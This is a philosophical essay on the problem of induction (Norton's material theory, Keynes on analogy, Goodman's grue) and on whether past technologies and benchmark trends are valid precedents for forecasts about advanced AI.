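Marc Lange replied to Okasha in 2002 that people must be entitled to their background beliefs, not just have them. An astronomer who cites the theory of planetary motion needs some reason to think that the theory will still hold tomorrow. Lange also argued that scientists often have little theory to cite, giving examples from astronomy and from macroecology, the study of large-scale patterns in where species live and how common they are. In a passage that Kelly quotes, Lange concludes that scientists in "remarkably theoretically barren" contexts had justly extended the regularities they observed to unexamined cases. Peden (2022), in *The Material Theory of Induction at the Frontiers of Science*, calls such contexts "the frontiers of science".

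Kelly traces the problem of entitlement back to the first inductive inference anyone ever made. He considers people who have observed many particular things but have not yet inferred anything beyond them. If every inductive inference requires prior knowledge of some general fact, these people can't make their first one, because they could have learned such a fact only by induction. Sober had already conceded much of this, holding that the argument fails but that Hume's skeptical conclusion survives.

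Norton answers that people can begin by guessing at a general hypothesis. They adopt it provisionally, use it to draw inferences, and later look for evidence that it is true. If they find none, they have to give up the inferences. This is a plausible account of how a new science starts, but it won't satisfy a skeptic, who will doubt the later evidence too.

Lange's point about entitlement doesn't support premise 4. If astronomers aren't entitled to their theory of planetary motion, they weren't entitled to it before anyone said that AI is different. Forecasters who accept precedents about AI would then be no more entitled to that theory than those who reject them.

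The point about theory-poor science is more awkward for the rejecter. Suppose they dismiss precedents because no theory shows which regularities will extend to advanced AI. Lange's scientists had little theory either, so the rejecter must either say those scientists were wrong to extend what they had observed or explain what they had that AI forecasters lack. Saying the scientists were wrong would mean rejecting much more than precedents about AI, though not modern eclipse predictions, which are well supported by theory.

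How theory-poor advanced AI is depends on what one wants to predict, and predictions about energy have strong theory behind them. Norton describes a popular lecture from the winter of 1862–63 in which the physicist Hermann Helmholtz set out the evidence that energy is conserved. Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, heat, chemical reactions and electric currents, and each time found that a capacity for work lost in one form reappeared in another. Later physics has strengthened the case. Forecasters can therefore say that even a superintelligence won't run on a perpetual motion machine, without comparing it to any earlier computer program.

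Forecasters have no comparable theory of what a system far more intelligent than humans would want. They are in a worse position on that question than an astronomer who has little theory but can observe the planets, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

The example of energy also shows that even if induction rests on many separate assumptions, rejecting all precedents about AI can cast doubt on some predictions outside AI. Someone who says that AI will affect jobs differently from steam engines doesn't question the laws of physics. But someone who rejects every precedent must also suspend the conservation of energy for AI, and engineers rely on the same law when they design power stations. If AI might be an exception to that law, the rejecter needs a reason to think that power stations are not.

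### A bare reason and a specific one

Whether a rejection spreads in this way depends on the reason for it. Suppose two people reject the argument that because earlier machines didn't cause lasting unemployment, AI won't either. One says only that AI is new, so the record of earlier machines is irrelevant. The other says that earlier machines took over some kinds of work and left people free to move into others, whereas advanced AI may be able to do every kind.

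Someone who rejects precedents only because AI is new needs a general principle to get from novelty to a lack of support. It would have to be something like "if a case is new in some respect, no past case supports any prediction about it." But the total solar eclipse due on August 2, 2027 is also new. It has never happened before, and the Moon's average distance from the Earth will be slightly greater than at any eclipse on record, because the Moon is slowly moving away. By the same principle, nobody has any reason to expect the eclipse. The number of separate assumptions behind induction makes no difference here, because the principle rules out all of them. Premise 4 is therefore correct about anyone who gives novelty as their only reason.

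It is wrong about the other person, who argues that the past outcome depended on a condition that AI may not meet. Workers who lost their jobs to machines could find new ones because there was still work that machines couldn't do. Eclipses don't depend on that condition, and neither do many other precedents about AI. Someone could accept the objection and still use the history of electricity to estimate how quickly businesses will adopt AI. The objection could also turn out to be false. If people kept finding paid work that AI couldn't do, that would be evidence against it, but would have no bearing on whether AI is new.

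AI is much newer than an eclipse or a loaf of bread, as a defender of the bare reason might reply, but a large amount of novelty doesn't show which predictions will fail. The standard warehouse package in the survey of IT managers was new to the Czech Republic, but that mattered only if it made the package harder to install there. Similarly, someone who says that advanced AI will be the first technology to surpass people at every task has named an important difference, but they still have to explain, for each prediction they reject, why that difference matters to the outcome.

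A person could in principle find a relevant difference between AI and each precedent, and so reject them all while still trusting astronomers about eclipses. But they would have to avoid a quantifier shift of their own. Even if every precedent differs from AI in some relevant way, it doesn't follow that one difference makes them all irrelevant. Someone with good but unrelated objections to precedents from history, biology and engineering does not yet have an objection to the next one, from economics.

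## Which facts license a prediction about AI

Anyone who rejects a precedent for a specific reason has to say what made past cases a guide to new ones, and why AI lacks it. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton gives a general theory of what makes past cases a guide. He agrees with Sober that different inferences rely on different assumptions, and argues that facts about the subject matter, rather than a universal rule, separate good inductive inferences from bad ones. These facts differ from one subject to the next.

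### Bismuth and wax

Norton compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some As are B, so all As are B". But the inference about wax is weak, while chemists trust the one about bismuth so completely that textbooks give the melting points of elements based on a few measurements. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain contrasts like this would have solved the problem of induction.

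Norton explains that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. The fact about elements is a warranting fact, a fact about a particular domain that makes an inductive inference in that domain good. The inference is still inductive because the fact holds only generally. Sulfur, for instance, comes in several forms with different melting points.

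Someone who wants a universal rule could restrict it to "uniform" classes. Norton replies that unless the rule mentions facts about bismuth and wax, a uniform class is just one for which the rule works. More specific rules are too restrictive. Bertrand Russell proposed five postulates to support induction, one of which was that things cannot act on each other at a distance. If all induction depended on that postulate, nobody could learn from experience in a universe where they can.

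With the right background knowledge, a tiny sample can be enough to support a generalization. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) recounts how Marie Curie extracted a few tenths of a gram of radium from tons of uranium ore residue, then described the crystal form of radium chloride in general after seeing only a few samples. Chemists had spent the previous century working out how to classify crystals. They knew that a substance generally forms crystals of one family, with exceptions such as carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond. Curie also knew that radium behaves chemically much like barium, and the new crystals looked exactly like those of barium chloride, so a hundred more samples would have added little.

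The facts that license a prediction can also depend on human arrangements. Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, contrasts electrons with gold coins. Physicists can measure the mass of one electron and infer the mass of them all, but nobody can infer the weight of other gold coins from weighing one. If a single government had a strictly enforced monopoly on minting gold coins, and made only one type by a reliable process, then weighing one coin would be enough, but only while the monopoly lasted.

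### The benchmark induction

Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. A forecaster might argue that AI models will largely solve the next hard benchmark within about two years because they did so with each previous one. This argument has nearly the same form as the inferences about bismuth and wax, and three recent benchmarks appear to support it.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%.

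ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

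Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark covering many academic disciplines. The paper of that name (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

These gains took fourteen months, eight months and twenty-two months. All three fit the forecaster's premise if 74.2% counts as largely solving a test. However, they don't show that *each* hard benchmark has gone the same way, because a list of only solved benchmarks leaves out any that models haven't solved. A fair test would list every hard benchmark by its launch date and only then look up the scores.

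A few samples of bismuth are enough to predict the melting point of the rest, but a few samples of wax are not, because "wax" covers many different substances. Hard benchmarks seem more like wax. They include tests of mathematics, puzzle-solving and expert knowledge, which mainly have in common that models did badly on them at first. Even if models had gone on to do well on every hard benchmark so far, we would need some further fact to justify predicting that they will do well on the next one.

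The way people choose benchmarks may license a prediction. Designers want a test that can compare models over the next few years, so they have a reason to pick problems that are beyond today's models, but not far beyond. If the next designers do this, the next benchmark will probably follow the same course as the last three. But a low starting score doesn't show that models will soon pass a test. Models might score 0% on problems they narrowly miss, and also on running a company profitably for ten years, which no model could do within two years.

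The way developers train models also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards successful attempts, which works best when the program can recognize success. This supports the forecast if the next benchmark has answers that are easy to check, but not if it requires good judgment on questions where experts disagree. Facts about training can also support a prediction about scores without supporting one about ability. If developers train a model on questions very similar to those in the test, its score will probably rise even if the model gets no better at the work the test was meant to measure.

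Developers also keep adding computing power. If this caused much of the past improvement, the forecast depends on developers continuing to add it and on further additions having a similar effect. Like the government mint in Reiss's example, this practice is a human arrangement that could end. A forecaster who knows that companies have already paid for the next two years' chips has good grounds for a two-year forecast and much weaker grounds for a twenty-year one.

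Norton makes a similar point about climate change in a 2025 reply to commentators on *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. Norton argues that scientists expect warming to continue because of the specific findings of climate science, not because past regularities tend to persist. Scientists can also use those findings to work out what would slow the warming, whereas someone who has only a graph of AI benchmark scores can't say what would make the scores level off.

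The forecaster might reply that we should assume a trend will continue unless we have a reason to doubt it. The philosopher Alan Baker has defended a general version of this rule: if all observed Fs have been G, people may infer that the next F will be G unless they have a reason not to. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, answers that a default is worth having only if it is usually right. "Lightning strikes the tallest object" is a good default because lightning usually does. But Baker's rule gives false results for most substitutions for F and G, and it looks reliable only because people choose sensible examples. A forecaster who showed that extending AI trends has usually worked could still treat them as a default, but that default would rest on a finding about AI rather than a rule of logic.

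Pessimists about AI progress also need a fact that warrants their predictions. Before modern chemistry, people had failed to turn lead into gold and to make organic matter from inorganic matter, and they could have concluded that both were impossible. As Norton points out, chemists could tell the two failures apart only after they learned which substances were elements. No chemical process turns one element into another, so the failure with lead was permanent, whereas people had failed to make organic matter only because they hadn't found the right methods. Someone who infers that no model will ever do a task because none has done it yet needs a similar reason to think that the obstacle will last.

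### Turning a slogan into a list

On Norton's theory, a person who objects to a prediction about AI has to claim that the fact that would license it doesn't hold for AI. Saying only that AI is unprecedented is not enough. Norton also applies the theory to analogies, so the same is true of objections to comparisons with a single past case. The table gives four examples.

| Prediction | Fact that would license it | Evidence against that fact |
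|---|---|---|
| Models will largely solve the next hard benchmark within two years | Developers will keep adding computing power, and it will keep raising scores on tests of this type | Spending levels off, or scores stop responding to it |
| Businesses will adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity | Businesses must reorganize to benefit from AI, as they did for electricity | Firms gain a lot from AI without changing how they work |
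| AI won't cause lasting unemployment | People will still be able to find paid work that machines can't do | AI systems learn each new kind of job as soon as it appears |
| People will keep control of AI systems, as rulers controlled coerced populations | People will have the same advantages over AI systems that those rulers had over their subjects | AI systems acquire abilities that cancel those advantages |

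Each of these facts can be investigated, and the evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. If spending on computing power leveled off, that would weaken the prediction about benchmarks but wouldn't show whether people can control AI. Someone who rejects all four predictions might be right, but would have to argue against each one separately.

Those arguments would also require evidence about AI, such as the range of jobs AI systems have already learned to do. So a person who fills in the list with good reasons no longer rejects all precedents about AI.

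Showing that a warranting fact is false is also different from showing that nobody knows whether it is true. Reiss objects that scientists often rely on postulates whose truth is still in doubt, so established facts can't be all that drives their inferences. Norton replies that whether an inference is good depends on whether the warranting fact is true, while whether anyone can know that it is good depends on what they know about that fact. If nobody knows whether developers will keep adding computing power, the benchmark inference may be good even though nobody is yet justified in trusting it. A rejecter who has shown only that the warranting fact is unknown has a reason to suspend judgment and look for evidence, but no reason to expect that AI systems will fail to beat the next benchmark.

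Agreement on the facts might not end every dispute. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues against Norton that the central controversies about induction concern normative questions about the proper standards and aims of inference. Two forecasters could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether 74.2% means a test is largely solved, or about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

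Norton's reply to a related point from Reiss addresses the disagreement about governments. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. They asked because they cared about the answer, and their alarm was relevant to what they should do about the risk, but how strongly the evidence supported each answer depended only on the physics. Likewise, a government may act on weak evidence of a catastrophe because so much is at stake, but the stakes don't make the evidence stronger.

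A more radical objection is that some good inductions have no warranting fact. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses a challenge from Richard Dawid, who adapted one of Norton's own thought experiments to describe inductions that seem reasonable even though no local fact licenses them. If Dawid is right, a rejecter can't refute a prediction about AI just by showing that it lacks a warranting fact. This would rarely matter in practice, because people know many facts about the machines, companies and economies that AI forecasts concern.

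### The regress of warranting facts

Chemists learned that elements have uniform properties by generalizing from samples. On Norton's theory, that generalization needed its own warranting fact, which someone also had to learn by induction, and so on. This threat of a regress is the main objection to the theory, and a rejecter can exploit it. If a forecaster says that more computing power will raise scores because it has done so before, the rejecter can ask why future models should respond as past ones did. If the forecaster cites their similar design, the rejecter can ask why similar designs should keep giving similar results.

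In 2003 Norton saw no proof that this regress was harmful. He thought that scientists routinely trace back the reasons for a claim, and that the chain might end in "brute facts of experience". John Worrall objected that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". A brute fact is presumably about a single case, such as this sample melting at this temperature, which raises Kelly's question again of how anyone made the first inductive inference. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argued that each warranting fact must be more general than the last. The chain would then lead back to something like Hume's uniformity principle, which Norton had hoped to do without.

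Norton later answered that support runs in more than one direction. Norton's 2025 summary of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* contrasts a tower, in which each layer of stones rests on the one below, with an arch, in which the two sides hold each other up. Archaeologists use objects of known historical date to calibrate radiocarbon dating, which estimates the age of organic remains from the radioactive carbon left in them. They also use radiocarbon dating to check dates reached by historical methods. Neither method is more general than the other, so tracing the support between them doesn't lead to ever more general principles.

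According to Norton, a new science begins with provisional hypotheses. They are like the scaffolding that holds up an unfinished arch, which can come down once scientists find independent evidence for the hypotheses. Sometimes they never find it. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy worked out the distances to the planets by supposing that the spheres carrying them were packed as closely as possible. Nobody found independent support for this hypothesis, and it failed along with the distances inferred from it. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets orbit the sun also yielded distances, and Newton's mechanics later strongly supported it.

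Critics doubt that circles of support are harmless. Julien Tricard argues that a claim can lend support only if it already has some, so claims that depend entirely on one another cannot support each other. Norton replies that science is full of claims that support each other without harm. The dating example shows this, but it also suggests that Tricard is partly right. Historians have written records that don't depend on radiocarbon, and physicists can measure how fast radioactive carbon decays without using historical evidence. Each method has some evidence of its own, which the agreement between them strengthens.

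Norton accepts that some circular reasoning is worthless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a psychic looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls make good predictions and sees that they do. People could defend many rival methods in this way, so the reasoning doesn't help anyone choose between them. For Norton, circular reasoning does harm if it leads to a contradiction or, as in this example, leaves the answer undetermined. Scientists usually deal with a contradiction by revising one of the claims and with an undetermined answer by looking for more evidence.

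In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels presents Norton with a dilemma. If warranting facts license inferences whether or not anyone knows them, Hume's problem disappears, but a believer in universal rules could equally say that those rules are justified whenever the world happens to suit them. Scientists would also have no way to decide which inferences to make. If people do have to know the warranting facts, and know them because they fit into a set of mutually supporting beliefs, then the support between those beliefs is itself inductive, and induction is what needed justifying.

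Norton replies that anyone who appeals to facts to justify universal rules has adopted the material theory. To decide which inferences to make, scientists can look up the warranting fact and trace the evidence for it through the rest of their science. This is a good answer for someone who doubts one inference and trusts the others. It won't satisfy a skeptic who doubts all of them at once, so Skeels's second objection still has force against Norton's claim to have dissolved Hume's problem. But most people who reject precedents about AI accept chemistry and archaeology, so a forecaster can answer them by connecting a claim about AI to things they already believe.

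### How well connected knowledge of AI is

Norton's answer to the regress works best for mature sciences. If elements turned out not to have uniform properties, chemists and physicists would have to give up a large part of what they know. Because so many results depend on this uniformity, a mistake about it would have shown up long ago. Norton concedes that justification may be only partial early in a new science, when scientists rely on some hypotheses that have little support of their own.

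The amount of independent support for claims about AI varies with the question, as does the strength of the theory behind them. Forecasts of energy use have as much independent support as claims in chemistry, while claims about what a superintelligence would want have hardly any. Claims about which kinds of training produce which abilities fall in between. Much of the evidence for them comes from a few families of models that a handful of companies built in similar ways, so an error could go unnoticed for longer than it would in chemistry.

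Some arguments about AI also go in very small circles. A forecaster might say that benchmark scores are rising because models are becoming more capable in general, and then cite the rising scores as evidence of that greater capability. The scores might also be rising because developers are getting better at preparing models for tests. The remedy, which Norton recommends for undetermined answers, is to find evidence from outside the circle. Success on problems that nobody wrote as a test is such evidence, and AI systems have already solved open research problems in mathematics. That supports a claim about mathematical ability, but a claim about general ability needs similar evidence from other fields.

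Forecasts of spending and progress can be circular too. Companies buy computing power because they expect better models, and the models improve partly because of that computing power. Norton mentions a harmless loop in physics, where changing electric and magnetic fields affect each other and together produce light waves. Physicists can measure both fields. But a forecaster who predicts progress from expected spending and spending from expected progress, without checking either against actual budgets and results, could just as consistently predict that both will collapse.

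Norton expects accumulating evidence to settle the competition between rival bodies of belief. When new evidence favors one side, that side gains facts that license further inferences and its rival loses some, so a small lead tends to grow. Something like this could happen between people who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies and people who expect it to break with them, because they disagree about many things that can be observed in the next few years, such as how fast businesses adopt AI. This process would help less with a prediction of human extinction, because the most direct evidence would come too late for anyone to use.

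## Whether all inductive inference is analogy

Someone who practices cross-domain rejection keeps only evidence about AI itself, such as test results and spending figures. Their motto could be "no analogies, only data". This position is consistent only if people can learn from data without relying on analogy, which Hume thought was impossible.

### Hume and Keynes on resemblance

Hume wrote in *Of the Reason of Animals*, a section of the *Enquiry*, that all reasoning about matters of fact is "founded on a species of Analogy". People expect a cause to have the effects they have seen similar causes have. When the causes are exactly similar, nobody doubts the conclusion, so everyone expects a new piece of iron to be heavy and to hold together, like all the iron they have come across. The less similar the causes are, the weaker the inference, but it still has some force. Anatomists who have proved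 that blood circulates in a frog or a fish can therefore presume that it circulates in all animals.

Hume relied on a comparison between species to support his account of induction. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back. It learned this from experience, but surely not by reasoning that nature is uniform, so Hume attributed its expectations to habit. He then argued by analogy that human expectations also come from habit. Someone who accepts only comparisons within a kind could keep the inference about iron but would have to give up Hume's inference from dogs to humans.

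Similarly, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) argued in *Induction and Analogy* that every inductive argument rests partly on analogy, because the cases behind a generalization must at least resemble each other in being instances of it. He called the properties that a set of cases share their positive analogy, and those in which they differ their negative analogy. To generalize is to claim that one resemblance always comes with another. "All swans are white", for example, means that things alike in being swans are also alike in being white.

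Differences among past cases make a generalization stronger. Suppose every swan someone has seen was white, but all of them lived on English rivers. Perhaps only English swans are white. A white swan from another country would remove that doubt, while another hundred from the same rivers would do little to reduce it. Keynes thought new cases help mainly by removing resemblances among the past cases that the generalization ignores, such as the swans all being English.

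Because the leading AI models have similar designs, a pattern that appears in a thousand tests may depend on something the models happen to share. Finding the same pattern in animals or older machines would be evidence that it doesn't depend on the models' design. A forecaster who uses only data about AI gives up this way of checking conclusions drawn from that data.

Every inference also has to treat some differences as irrelevant, since a new case that matched the old ones in every respect would be one of them. For instance, all past cases share the property of being past, which no future case has. Keynes held that people judge directly that position in time and space alone makes no difference, though he found it hard to see how experience could support this judgment. But nobody can judge directly that the differences between a steam engine and an AI system are irrelevant to their effects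 on employment.

Keynes had less success in showing how much support an imperfect analogy gives. His theory assumed that the properties of things fall into a limited number of groups, and that the properties in each group occur together. From this he could show that known similarities between two things make a further similarity more probable, provided that there are no known differences. But Mary Hesse pointed out that the similarities leave the probability unchanged if there are significant known differences, as Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Since every precedent differs from AI in some known way, Keynes's theory can't justify Hume's claim that a weaker resemblance still gives some support.

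### One kind or two

A forecaster who wants only data can reply that Hume and Keynes stretch the word "analogy" too far. A chemist who expects a second sample of bismuth to melt at the same temperature as the first is generalizing within one kind of thing, and earlier chemists have already worked out which resemblances matter for elements. Someone who expects AI to spread as electricity did is comparing two kinds of thing, and still has to work out which of their resemblances matter.

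This difference explains why a single case is sometimes enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine held that one instance can confirm a generalization about a natural kind, and Nancy Cartwright argues that scientists can sometimes generalize from one careful experiment. But in most arguments that people call analogies, the person arguing doesn't know which properties are essential. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound with a similar structure to morphine. It made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also be a narcotic, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. The guess was reasonable, but nobody could have been as confident of it as chemists are about bismuth.

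Projection within a kind also makes counting easier. An insurer can count how many of a thousand drivers had accidents. Someone comparing AI with electricity has only two things, and can count only their properties. John Stuart Mill proposed counting these, so that two things that agree in nine out of ten known properties have a 90% chance of agreeing in another. But there is no fixed list of properties to count. AI and electricity both cost money, need cables and alarm some people, and anyone who wants a higher score can add more shared properties. The entry also points out that the person drawing up the list usually favors one side.

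Hume and Keynes are right that every inductive inference relies on resemblance, but it matters a great deal whether anyone has found out which resemblances are relevant.

### Exchangeability and the rule of succession

Probability theory has a precise counterpart to the idea that cases belong to the same kind, called exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if their order makes no difference to the probabilities the forecaster assigns. For example, if someone draws balls from an urn and puts each one back before drawing the next, drawing white and then black is as probable as drawing black and then white. Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalize Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of cases as exchangeable reasons as if each case were a draw from an urn whose proportions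 are fixed but unknown.

If the forecaster also initially treats every proportion as equally probable, the result is Laplace's rule of succession. It covers mixed records as well as the unbroken runs in Smithson's example. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability of a success in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where a success is any occurrence of the outcome being predicted, good or bad. For instance, after 90 white balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next ball is white is 91/102, or about 89%.

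The assumption about proportions matters, because a forecaster who treats every sequence as equally probable also treats the order as irrelevant, but never learns.

Treating AI as exchangeable with twenty earlier technologies is a strong assumption. It implies that, before looking at the record, a forecaster who expected exactly one of the twenty-one to cause a disaster would have thought it as likely to be the steam engine as AI. Few people on either side of the debate would accept that, but they can still consider the earlier technologies relevant. Henderson mentions a weaker assumption, partial exchangeability, which allows for several types of case. Order makes no difference within a type, but a case's type does matter. Results for one type can still be evidence about another, just as finding that one coin is biased might lead someone to suspect other coins from the same mint.

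### Giving precedents less weight

A simple way to represent partial relevance is to give each past case a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The rule of succession then becomes (1 + ws)/(2 + wn). Suppose people feared that each of twenty earlier technologies would cause lasting mass unemployment, and none did. The estimated chance that AI will cause it then depends on *w*.

| Weight of each past case | Number of full cases this equals | Estimated chance |
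|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

A forecaster who gives the precedents no weight stays at the 50% they started with. That figure comes only from treating the two outcomes alike, so it has no more support than any other use of the principle of indifference. If they had started at 10% with the same readiness to learn, giving the precedents full weight would have lowered their estimate to 0.9%, and giving them no weight would have left it at 10%. A forecaster can also choose any weight in between, so one who thinks AI is very different from earlier technologies can still learn something from them.

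The weight also has a counterpart in inductive logic. Henderson describes Rudolf Carnap's family of rules, which for two possible outcomes gives the probability (s + k)/(n + 2k), where *k* is any positive number. Setting *k* to 1/*w* gives the weighted rule, so a forecaster who counts each precedent as a tenth of a case learns exactly as slowly as one who uses Carnap's rule with *k* = 10.

The weighted rule can mislead if all the precedents have the same flaw. At a weight of 0.1, two hundred harmless technologies would bring the estimate back down to 4.5%. That makes sense if each precedent differs from AI in its own way, because the differences might then cancel out. But suppose that unemployment never lasted because workers could always move to jobs that machines couldn't do. A forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that AI still belongs with the other technologies and a 90% chance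 that their record has no bearing on it. The estimate is then 0.1 × 4.5% + 0.9 × 50%, or about 45%, and more precedents of the same type would hardly change it. As with the English swans, the forecaster needs a different type of case, or evidence about AI itself.

Giving a precedent a weight of a half rather than a tenth is an empirical judgment about how closely the effects of AI will follow those of earlier technologies. A forecaster could check how well the effects of older technologies predicted those of newer ones, and study which jobs AI is taking over and what happens to the workers. A weight of zero also needs evidence, because it means that the record carries no information. Being unsure whether the record is relevant isn't enough to justify it. Someone who thinks the right weight is equally likely to be 0 or 1 should estimate the chance at about 27%, halfway between the estimates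 those two weights give.

### What makes an analogy good

Philosophers disagree about whether there are general tests of a good analogy, and Norton thinks there are none. According to his material theory, an analogy is good only if some particular fact is true of both the source and the target, and people discover such facts by investigating the world.

One of Norton's examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, announced in 1610. Through a telescope, Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then merged with the sunlit part, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the morning sun before the plains do. He calculated from their distance ahead of the edge that the highest mountain rose about four miles. The inference works because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Galileo hardly needed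 the Earth for this, as he could have made the same point with a person's head turning toward a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. A general resemblance to the Earth would have been a poor guide, because the moon also has large depressions that look like seas but contain no water.

Engineers use the Reynolds analogy in much the same way. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum through friction with the wall and also loses heat to the wall. The analogy is that both losses happen by the same mechanism. Its equation is f/8 = St, where *f* measures friction and *St* (the Stanton number) measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers can work out *f* fairly easily from the drop in pressure along the tube, and then infer the heat transfer, which is much harder to measure. They needed measurements to find that the equation is roughly right for gases in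 turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow, because listing the similarities between heat and momentum could not have revealed those limits.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal logic of analogy exists, but argues that Norton's theory fits only some analogies. People often draw an analogy before they know the shared fact, and the analogy leads them to look for it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. Even to a mathematician who doesn't yet know a theorem covering both cases, this makes it plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to a given length. Some nineteenth-century physicists also suggested that hydrogen gives off light at separate frequencies for the same reason that a tuning fork gives off separate tones. They had no independent evidence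 for this, and it turned out to be false, but Bartha thinks it was worth investigating.

Bartha therefore proposes tests that are "quasi-formal", meaning that they follow a general pattern but take judgment to apply. The first step is to identify the critical factors, the features of the source that were essential to its outcome. At least one of them must be known to hold in the target, and none can be known to be missing from it. An analogy that passes both tests makes its conclusion worth investigating, but doesn't show how probable the conclusion is.

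Norton replies that his theory is about what makes an analogical inference good, not about how scientists come up with one. Scientists need not know the shared fact, just as people can reason validly without being able to name a rule of logic. But if no such fact exists, the inference is a fallacy. Norton accepts that the analogy between hydrogen and sound is a fallacy, because the frequencies of hydrogen have a quantum explanation.

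Norton's standard is the right one for deciding whether an analogy supports its conclusion, but it is hard to apply to advanced AI because many of the relevant facts are unknown. Bartha's tests are easier to apply at this stage, but they are lenient enough that two analogies with opposite conclusions can both pass. Passing also does not justify giving a precedent any particular weight.

Both standards would improve the argument that businesses will adopt AI slowly because they adopted electricity slowly. Norton would want evidence of a specific fact that is true of both technologies, such as that businesses gain little from them until they reorganize. He would also want to know which businesses it applies to, since it might be true of hospitals but not of software companies.

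Bartha would first ask why electricity spread slowly. Suppose this was because businesses had to reorganize and workers had to learn new skills. If workers also have to learn new skills to use AI, the analogy passes the first test. It would fail the second if it turned out that AI systems could reorganize a business by themselves, which electric motors never could. The possibility that they might isn't enough, because only known differences count. This rule would stop what AgentMa calls "disanalogy on demand", in which a defender answers a precedent with whatever difference an imagined system might have.

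### "No analogies, only data"

If all induction is analogy, a person who accepts data but no analogies contradicts themselves. The test scores of today's models are evidence about future models only because the models resemble each other, so rejecting all analogies means rejecting that evidence too. The person could reply that future AI will resemble present AI more closely than it resembles a precedent such as electricity. That is often true, and it is a good reason to give data about AI more weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring weaker analogies entirely.

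If projecting within a kind is different from analogy, the position is consistent but allows fewer predictions than it seems to. Data about current models would support predictions about next year's version of the same model, which developers will probably build and train in a similar way. The data would support predictions about a superintelligence only if it belonged to the same kind as current models, and many people who reject precedents deny that it would, as Ruthenis does for AGI. On that view, an inference from today's models to a superintelligence is an analogy between two kinds, so someone who accepts no analogies has to reject it, just as they reject the history of electricity as a precedent. They could still forecast next year's test scores, but not whether people will keep control of a superintelligence.

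More data may not settle which systems belong to the same kind. Two forecasters can agree on every measurement of a new system while one calls it another language model and the other calls it the first superintelligence, and both descriptions could be true.

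## Which descriptions of AI can be projected into the future

People may predict different things about a new system depending on whether they call it another language model or the first superintelligence, because the description affects which past cases they compare it with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the mid-twentieth century that every induction depends on such a choice of description, even an induction about the color of emeralds.

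### Green and grue

Suppose someone examines a thousand emeralds, finds them all green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show what is puzzling about this inference. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say January 1, 2031, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. The thousand emeralds are green and have already been examined, so they are also all grue, and the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that all emeralds are grue. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets the two arguments side by side. They have the same form and rest on the same observations, but the first implies that an emerald nobody examines until 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The second prediction doesn't require any emerald to change color, only that the emeralds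 nobody examines before 2031 are blue.

The uniformity principle, that the future will resemble the past, yields no prediction until we specify in which respects. If the unexamined emeralds are green, they resemble the examined ones in being green, and if they are blue, they resemble them in being grue. Roberts (2014) argues more generally in *Again With the Grue!* that people's observations always contain indefinitely many patterns, and that it is logically impossible for all of them to continue.

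The history of technology has the same ambiguity. Every technology so far has left people in control of it. Every technology so far also fits the description "appears before 2031 and leaves people in control, or appears later and does not." An optimist could project the first pattern into the future, and a pessimist could project the second. Few people would take the pessimist's argument seriously, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

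Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words a language starts with. He defined a second word, "bleen": an object is bleen if someone examines it before 2031 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2031, and otherwise bleen".

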